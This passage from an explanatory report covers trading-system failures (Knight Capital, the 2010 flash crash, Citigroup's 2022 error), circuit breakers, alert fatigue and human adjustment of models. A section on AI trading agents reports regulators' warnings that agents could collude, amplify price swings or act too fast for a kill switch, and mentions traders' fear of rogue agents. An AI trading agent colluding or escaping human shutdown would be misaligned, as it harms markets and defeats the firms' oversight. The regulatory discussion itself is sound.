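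The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### How the router lost count

The router, called SMARS, received a customer's order (the "parent" order) and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. The router might send child orders for 400, 300 and 300 shares to three exchanges. It counts the shares bought as trades go through and stops at 1,000. If the count never reaches the code that sends child orders, the router keeps sending the same three orders. After ten rounds it has bought 10,000 shares. The customer takes 1,000, and the firm is left with the other 9,000. With a sell order, the firm ends up "short", meaning that it has sold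 shares it does not own and must buy them later.

Knight had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted shares in this way. It stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was filled, but the fault did no harm for seven years because no order activated the function.

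In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July it installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

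On 1 August the seven updated servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router.

The fault turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

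### Warnings that nobody used

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails to a group of Knight staff. The 97 emails named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". They were set off by some of the new programme's orders, which were meant for trading before the open. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody used them after the open to find the cause. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had faced too many alarms at once, whereas Knight's staff received an accurate message with no alarm to draw their attention to it. Anyone who read it would still have had to recognise the name of a function that the firm had retired nine years earlier.

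The unwanted trades collected in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had taken place. It did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them, and it produced no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

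Only an automatic hard block, a control that stops an action and that the user cannot dismiss, could have enforced the account's limit. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, too fast for a person to react even with a better display. A person with a clear alarm could still have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router within the first few minutes.

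Knight had a control on order prices, but it did not apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. The router also had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check would have revealed the fault even if nobody knew about Power Peg.

### Repairing before stopping

Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

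The SEC does not explain why the team did this, but it was a reasonable thing to try. The trouble had started on the new code's first day, and undoing a recent change is a common response to a software fault. But the old software had been safe only because no order carried the flag. The team did not know this, and its change spread the fault from one server to eight.

To disconnect the router, staff would have needed to know only that it was trading far more than customers had ordered. They could have looked for the cause afterwards. The 737 MAX pilots did not have this option, because they had to keep flying while they worked out what was wrong.

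If the loss had grown evenly, each extra minute would have cost Knight about $10 million, probably far more than needlessly interrupting trading for a few minutes would have cost. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight already used automatic shutdowns elsewhere, stopping some strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses passed a limit. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade, but did not consider whether its other systems needed similar protection.

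### What the market access rule required

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010. Known as the market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar venue. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
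- reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates
- restrict access to trading systems to people and accounts the broker has approved
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of trades

The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control and review the whole system at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

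Rule 15c3-5 relies mainly on blocking bad orders before they reach the market, which does not depend on a person noticing a problem, and it does not mention a kill switch. Knight relied on people watching PMON, which could not block orders. The SEC also held that the rule's general duty to manage risk covered installing software and responding to incidents. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, observed that brokers had no formal guidance on the rule at the time and so had to learn its scope from the SEC's order against Knight.

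Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the failure had cost Knight, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

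### European rules on kill switches and testing

European law is more explicit about stopping automated trading. The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, also remain in force in Britain. Several of their provisions correspond to what went wrong at Knight.

| Failure at Knight | Requirement in RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the old code after moving the count | Test before a substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading |
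| The router repeated orders without limit | Disable a system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it on again |
| Staff could not quickly trace the positions | Be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order |
| Staff had no instructions for disconnecting | Have a policy on using the kill switch and arrangements for shutting down a system |

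These requirements might not have prevented the original mistake. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review a significant change before it happens, but Knight's technician missed the server during the installation. A firm also needs to check afterwards that every server is running the same code.

The kill switch in RTS 6 lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This alone would have done little for Knight, whose orders were turning into trades at nearly 1,500 a second. The firm also had to stop the router from sending new orders, which RTS 6 covers separately through the automatic disabling and shutdown arrangements. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of using one button for all its systems, provided that a single decision can withdraw every order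 at once.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that an algorithm cannot keep repeating child orders as Knight's did. It also calls for someone independent of the trader to monitor trading, but not an IT department, whose staff lack the authority to challenge a trader. Knight had left the response mainly to its technology staff. The briefing is non-binding guidance.

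Firms do not always meet the existing rules. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten trading firms, it found weaknesses in governance, testing and deployment, although most of the firms understood their obligations, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

### The cost of an automatic stop

Knight still held its positions after the router was stopped, and its final loss was about 7% of their combined value. A general rise or fall in the market would have done limited damage, because Knight would have gained on one group of stocks while losing on the other. But its own orders had helped push up the prices of the stocks it was buying and push down the prices of those it was selling. When such orders stop and prices move back, a firm loses on both groups, and closing the positions quickly can add to the loss.

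An automatic stop can also create a risk. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of shares and plans to offset them by selling the same amount of index futures, a position that gains value if the market falls. If the stop takes effect when the firm has sold only $40 million of futures, it still has $60 million exposed. A 3% fall in the market would then cost it $1.8 million, even if a false alarm triggered the stop.

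Stopping the system therefore hands control to people, who have to manage the remaining positions without necessarily knowing how they arose. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market, to have another way to manage outstanding orders and positions, and to test these arrangements every year. A sensible design would block orders that increase the firm's positions while letting authorised staff reduce those positions by hand. RTS 6 could accommodate this, because it lets a firm send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person approves it.

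### Stopping AI-driven trading

Supervisors are now considering whether such controls will work for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder for others to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning was about what agents might do, so it does not contradict his earlier statement, which was about how firms were using AI.

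Trading firms seem to be adopting autonomous AI cautiously. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that they used it mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Traders quoted by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, expect to keep their jobs for some time, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission scheduled a forum for 28 October on whether and how its rules apply to agents' trades, EconoTimes reported in *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

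Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. She raised the possibility of controls to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Exchanges already halt trading after some extreme price movements. Breeden asked whether AI agents require further safeguards, but did not propose a specific rule. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, put more emphasis on responsibility. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), he said accountability must stay clear as agents enter trading, and that firms must design them with "the right human oversight".

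The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that AI agents may act too fast for staff to escalate a problem and use a kill switch. Some members of the consortium, a panel of industry and academic experts that advises the Bank and the FCA, also worried that shutting down one system could block payments elsewhere. That risk depends on what else uses the system, which a firm would need to find out before an emergency.

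At the panel's next meeting, a working group suggested four steps for dealing with a failing AI system: identify the type of failure, detect its signs, establish what evidence is needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. It is unclear from the Bank of England's June minutes whether the steps are for planning or for use during a failure. They make sense for planning, but a firm that followed them in order during live trading could repeat Knight's mistake of trying to diagnose the fault before stopping the system. The case for stopping first is stronger with AI because a model may respond differently to the same input, which makes a fault harder to reproduce and explain.

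Limits on orders can work without such an explanation. A cap on a firm's total position blocks any order that would exceed it, whether the order came from old code or a neural network. ESMA expects firms to take account of AI-generated trading signals when they set these limits, and warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It also says that contracts for algorithms supplied by another company should let the trading firm suspend them without the supplier's consent or help.

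## The market crashes of May 2010 and May 2022: automatic halts and dismissed warnings

A kill switch could have stopped Knight's orders, but no firm can stop a market-wide fall. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The recovery came just after an automatic five-second halt in one market. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings and accidentally started selling shares across Europe, and European markets briefly fell.

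### How the buyers ran out in 2010

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC jointly wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned.

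The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

The first buyers included arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders wanted to hold few contracts, so they soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds shortly before the halt, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

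The algorithm counted this reselling as ordinary volume. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, which sets the algorithm's sales target for the next minute at 4,500. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until volume doubles, the target doubles to 9,000, although nobody new wants to buy. A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price dropped. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

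### Five seconds, then a recovery

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, automatically paused trading in the contract. Many investors leave "stop orders", which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, so one fall can set off sales that cause the next. The exchange's software pauses trading when executing such orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then resumed with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price. The E-mini stabilised and had returned to its pre-crash level by 2:55 p.m.

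A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out what is happening. If the pause helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders accumulate, many of them from other programs.

People had more influence in the stock market. According to the joint staff report, many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. They did not know whether the prices on their screens were real or whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares because volume had risen about tenfold.

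So few orders remained that some trades took place at absurd prices. Some of these were "stub quotes", placeholder prices posted by market makers (firms that offer both to buy and to sell), who never expected to trade at them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and recovered to $39.51 a minute later. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices. By about 3 p.m. firms had checked their data and systems, and most had returned to the market.

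The firms that paused their automated systems because the data looked wrong made the kind of override that Knight's staff failed to make. Each pause protected the firm but also removed orders that others were relying on.

### What is disputed about the cause

Fortune (2016) reports that many people criticised the official account and that the CME contested it. One difficulty with that account is that the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the rest while prices were rising. The size of the order therefore does not explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

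High-frequency traders may not have behaved unusually. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before in *The Flash Crash*. The fast traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, but the slower market makers' did not. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. This evidence suggests that regulators could not have prevented the crash just by keeping fast traders in the market. But the study does not independently confirm the official account, because that account drew on an early version of the same research.

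Another suspect is Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used spoofing. He placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. His main program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, shortly before the steepest fall.

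Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They found that sell orders far from the current price, as most of his were, had almost no relationship with later prices. Their simulation supports the official explanation that a large sale in an unsettled market caused the crash. They cannot rule out, however, that an algorithm reacted to the distant orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows how their algorithms worked.

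Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage. US shares trade on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally connect them, so a seller on one exchange benefits from buyers on the others. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges had drifted apart just before the crash, and the first shares to show this were the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. A loss of arbitrage is also compatible with the official account, since it would have made the same sale more damaging.

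The effect of the pause is uncertain too. In testimony later that month, CME Group, the exchange's owner, credited it with stabilising the market. Futures stopped falling at the pause, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation in public records of share trades. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, firms began labelling them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough by itself.

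### Price bands and market-wide halts

Regulators acted before there was agreement about the cause. By October 2010, they had introduced halts for individual shares and were ending stub quotes, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010). From 2013, exchanges replaced those halts with price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which block trades at bad prices instead of halting trading after one has occurred.

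For most large companies' shares, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Suppose Accenture's reference price is $40:

1. Exchanges can execute trades only between $38 and $42. An order to sell at one cent cannot trade at that price.
2. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to $38, a 15-second countdown begins.
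3. If buyers take those offers, or sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds, trading continues.
4. If not, trading in the share stops for five minutes, and its main exchange then reopens it with an auction.

The reference price moves when the five-minute average changes by at least 1%. If Accenture's share price falls gradually until the average is $38.80, the band becomes $36.86 to $40.74. A steady decline can therefore continue without a halt, which is sensible if there is bad news about the company.

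Separate circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares. Before 3:25 p.m., they halt it for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 2010 crash did not reach the lowest threshold then in force, a 10% fall in the Dow, but it would have triggered the present 7% halt. The market first triggered that halt in March 2020, on four days at the start of the pandemic, and traders had 15 minutes each time to reconsider.

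### When halts disturbed the market: 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after steep falls in China. In *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share.

A market maker prices such a fund by adding up the value of its holdings. That morning many of the shares had opened late or were halted themselves, so market makers could not calculate what the funds were worth. They bid low or not at all, and some broad funds briefly traded more than 30% below their previous close, although their holdings had fallen much less.

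The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $50 but it reopened at $40. The bands were doubled to 10% just after the market opened, so the highest permitted price would be $44. Buyers willing to pay $49 would quickly push the fund to that limit and cause another five-minute halt. If it reopened at $44, the next limit would be $48.40, still below what buyers would pay. The reopening auctions could not jump straight to $49 because exchanges also limited how far an auction price could move.

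Exchanges changed the rules in two main ways. In 2016 they stopped using an early quote as the reference price for a share that had not yet traded, and used the previous day's close instead. In 2017 they changed how trading restarts after a halt. If buy and sell orders still don't match after five minutes, the main exchange now extends the halt for another five and allows a wider range of auction prices. Other exchanges, which could previously resume after ten minutes, must wait for the main exchange to reopen.

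These changes address unnecessary repeat halts but do not fully address the missing information. Halting trading in one share gives people time to judge its price, but it can also remove information they need to judge the prices of other shares.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which would push the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in a theoretical paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

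China's experience seems to support the idea that an approaching halt can speed up selling. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt if its main share index moved by 5% and an end to trading for the day if it moved by 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and its loss reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed after the halt. The authorities suspended the system the next day. Because the two thresholds were so close, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before trading ended for the day. However, investors were also worried about China's currency and about large shareholders selling, so the market might have fallen that far anyway.

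Studies of individual shares give mixed results. In Taiwan, which limited daily price changes to 7%, *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. In Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction, *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect. This difference makes sense if traders mainly fear a long wait, since a Taiwanese limit could keep them from selling for the rest of the day.

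A group of US exchanges and brokers reviewed the four market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Four days in one crisis are too little evidence to show whether halts generally work, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. The case for halts seems strongest when they are short and the next threshold is far away.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

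On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader usually had two tools for building such a "basket" of shares, but one was unavailable. In the other, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

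The trader checked the total, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), but looked at only one field. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields displayed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, 65 of the 711 concerned hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, which a trader could dismiss. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom. Because the price feed was missing, it showed only that the system could not find the value.

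The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. The hard blocks still stopped the largest orders. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
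| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade until cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which probably limited the damage more than any warning did. In almost 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

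The staff who monitored trading did not catch the error. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff noticed the market falling and searched the news for a reason. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders. The trader discovered the error at 9:07 a.m., when a risk display showed a large and growing negative position instead of the expected positive one, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts.

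Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined its London trading company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling. The PRA's criticism went well beyond one trader's mistake, because the regulator had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013.

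In a comment on the fines, Linklaters suggests that the pop-up's design may have trained traders over time to dismiss warnings. This is plausible, but the trader may also have seen little reason to read hundreds of lines about the basket after wrongly "confirming" that it was worth $58 million. Shortening the list would probably not have been enough, since the final window displayed a total more than 3,000 times too large and the trader still approved it.

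### Prescribing alerts and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means responding less to alerts because there are so many. Hospitals have studied it more closely than trading firms, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and records how they respond. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto et al., 2024) combined earlier studies and found that physicians overrode about 90% of alerts about drug combinations.

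Many of those overrides were probably right, since a doctor may already know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues judged 53% of a sample of overrides appropriate. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), Wong and colleagues judged 82% appropriate. They found actual or potential harm from a drug after 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7% of the appropriate ones.

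If doctors override 90 alerts in 100 and are right about 80% of the time, they correctly dismiss 72 and wrongly dismiss 18. The 72 correct dismissals also do harm indirectly, because doctors repeatedly dismiss an alert and see no bad result. The high share of justified overrides therefore shows that the software interrupts doctors too often, but the 18 wrong dismissals are still a concern.

Repeated alerts do seem to dull the response. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results suggest that the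 number of alerts competing for attention matters more than how long someone has been seeing them. Citigroup's single window with 711 warnings was an extreme case, and the crew of Ethiopian 302 faced a similar problem when one bad sensor set off alarms.

### What a hard block costs

A soft warning stops an action only if the person reconsiders, and it appears after they have already decided to act. It therefore protects less well against gross errors than a halt or a hard block, but it allows for exceptions that the designer did not foresee.

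In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert to prevent a drug interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) reported a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Clinicians gave up the second drug after 57% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the block also delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the researchers ended the trial early.

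Trading firms can use hard blocks more freely than hospitals because delaying a hedge usually does less harm than delaying an antibiotic. They still have to set the limit high enough to let legitimate trades through. Eleven days after the error, Citigroup introduced a hard block for its London desk on baskets worth more than $4 billion. This would have stopped the entire $444 billion basket, but the limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. Citigroup also tightened its limits on individual orders, which would catch some mistakes between $100 million, where the soft warning had started, and $4 billion. For the others, requiring approval from a second person who had not built the basket would be safer than showing the trader another pop-up.

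## Stock analysts and lenders: when human adjustment improves a model

Hard blocks and second approvals catch gross errors, but most disagreements between people and models in routine financial work are much smaller. An analyst may think a model's forecast for a share is somewhat low, or a lender may want to give a customer more credit than the customer's score supports. Nobody has to act within seconds, and either figure could be closer to the truth. Changing the model's output helps only if the person knows something the model does not, or makes better use of the same information.

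### An AI analyst against human analysts

Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast where a company's share price will be in 12 months. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a model to do the same job. They compared its forecasts with those analysts had made for the same shares at the same time, from 2001 to 2018, using a database of almost 950,000 forecasts by 11,341 analysts. An earlier draft (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The researchers gave the model no analysts' forecasts, only public information from before each analyst's forecast, including the company's accounts, past share prices, economic data and the wording of regulatory filings.

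*Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (Maryland Smith Research, 2024) reports that the AI was more accurate than analysts in 54.5% of cases. This small lead required more than a simple statistical model, which analysts beat about three-quarters of the time in the paper's draft. The draft's percentages differ slightly from the published ones. Against the final model, analysts' share of wins ranged from 26% in 2001 to 52% in 2010. The few analysts who had been in the more accurate half of their profession for five consecutive years matched it.

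Analysts also have reasons to be too optimistic, for instance when the company is a client of their employer. The researchers used machine learning to predict and remove each analyst's bias. In the published study, this raised the analysts' share of wins only from 45.5% to 46.5%, which suggests that the AI's lead came mostly from how it handled information. In the draft, the researchers had attributed about 69% of the gap to bias, so this part of the result is fragile.

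Analysts did better on small companies whose shares trade rarely, and on companies whose value lies more in research or know-how than in buildings and machines. They also did better on companies in financial distress or facing fast-changing competition. For these companies, the published figures leave out much of what matters, or the past is a poor guide to the future. The AI did better when a company had published a great deal of information.

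Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combined model was more accurate than the AI alone in 54.8% of forecasts, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's.

A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI is typically wrong by $10 a share and the analyst by $11. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically wrong by about $7.40. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both relied on the same company accounts, the average is typically wrong by about $10, about the same as the AI alone.

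In this study, however, the model did the combining, not the analysts. It learned from past results how much weight to give their forecasts. The study therefore shows that analysts have useful information, but not that they would adjust the AI's forecasts well if they saw them. There is reason to doubt that they would, because the radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities gained nothing on average.

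The draft has some indirect evidence on analysts who use machines themselves. When new data such as satellite images of shops' car parks became available, analysts covering the affected companies improved relative to the AI. The improvement came mainly at brokerages that were hiring AI specialists.

### A slider for lenders

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested human adjustment directly in *Machine plus man*. The lenders in their experiment were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), there were 428 lenders, with an average of more than 7,000 customers each.

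At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders received an on-screen slider set to the recommended limit, which they could move up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation. Many lenders needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved, and the slider made it easier to depart from the model by changing the limit in that report. Lenders without the slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than human judgment with the model alone.

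Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more overall. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payments over the next two months than the other lenders, so their adjustments probably contained real information.

The effect varied with the type of customer (the groups overlap):

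| Customers | Payment results for lenders with the slider, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Private companies without social media accounts | Better |
| Private companies with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | No clear difference |
| Companies that many lenders competed for | Worse |

A model has little data on a private company with no published accounts and no social media, but a supplier that deals with the company every month may know a good deal about it. For companies with more of a public presence, the lenders' knowledge did not measurably improve the model.

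Some lenders may have knowingly accepted worse results for contested customers in order to win sales. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so a lender who also cares about sales can have good reason to overrule it. Lenders with the slider did have a 68% larger increase in orders, but the order figures cover each lender's whole business, so they do not show whether the contested customers placed the extra orders.

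Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance, so the breakdown by customer is less reliable than the overall result, because researchers who compare many groups will find some differences by chance.

### When people do worse than the model

*Rise of the Machines* reports another randomised experiment, at one of the ten largest car-loan companies, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. This looks like the reverse of the slider experiment's result, where people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess.

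The lenders' private knowledge could explain why the results differ. A supplier learns about a customer through repeated orders, whereas a car-loan underwriter may know little beyond the application and the credit file. A complicated file is hard for a person to assess but gives an algorithm plenty of data.

The algorithm's advantage was also larger near approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. For example, an underwriter whose pay depends on the number of loans has a reason to approve an applicant who falls just short of the threshold. The experiment compared human underwriting with automated underwriting, so it does not directly measure the harm from overriding an algorithm's decisions.

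Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, did study people who had the final say, at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The lender relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021, according to slides on the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Since mid-2023, officers have made the decisions after seeing the AI's recommendation. They added more profit when they used more "soft" information that standard data leave out, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. This pattern fits both experiments.

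Employers may also be able to improve overrides by encouraging them. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. If the encouragement alone caused the improvement, the result is hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Encouragement may work for loan officers because they have time to reconsider a case and are not monitoring several other things at once.

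### The value of a small adjustment

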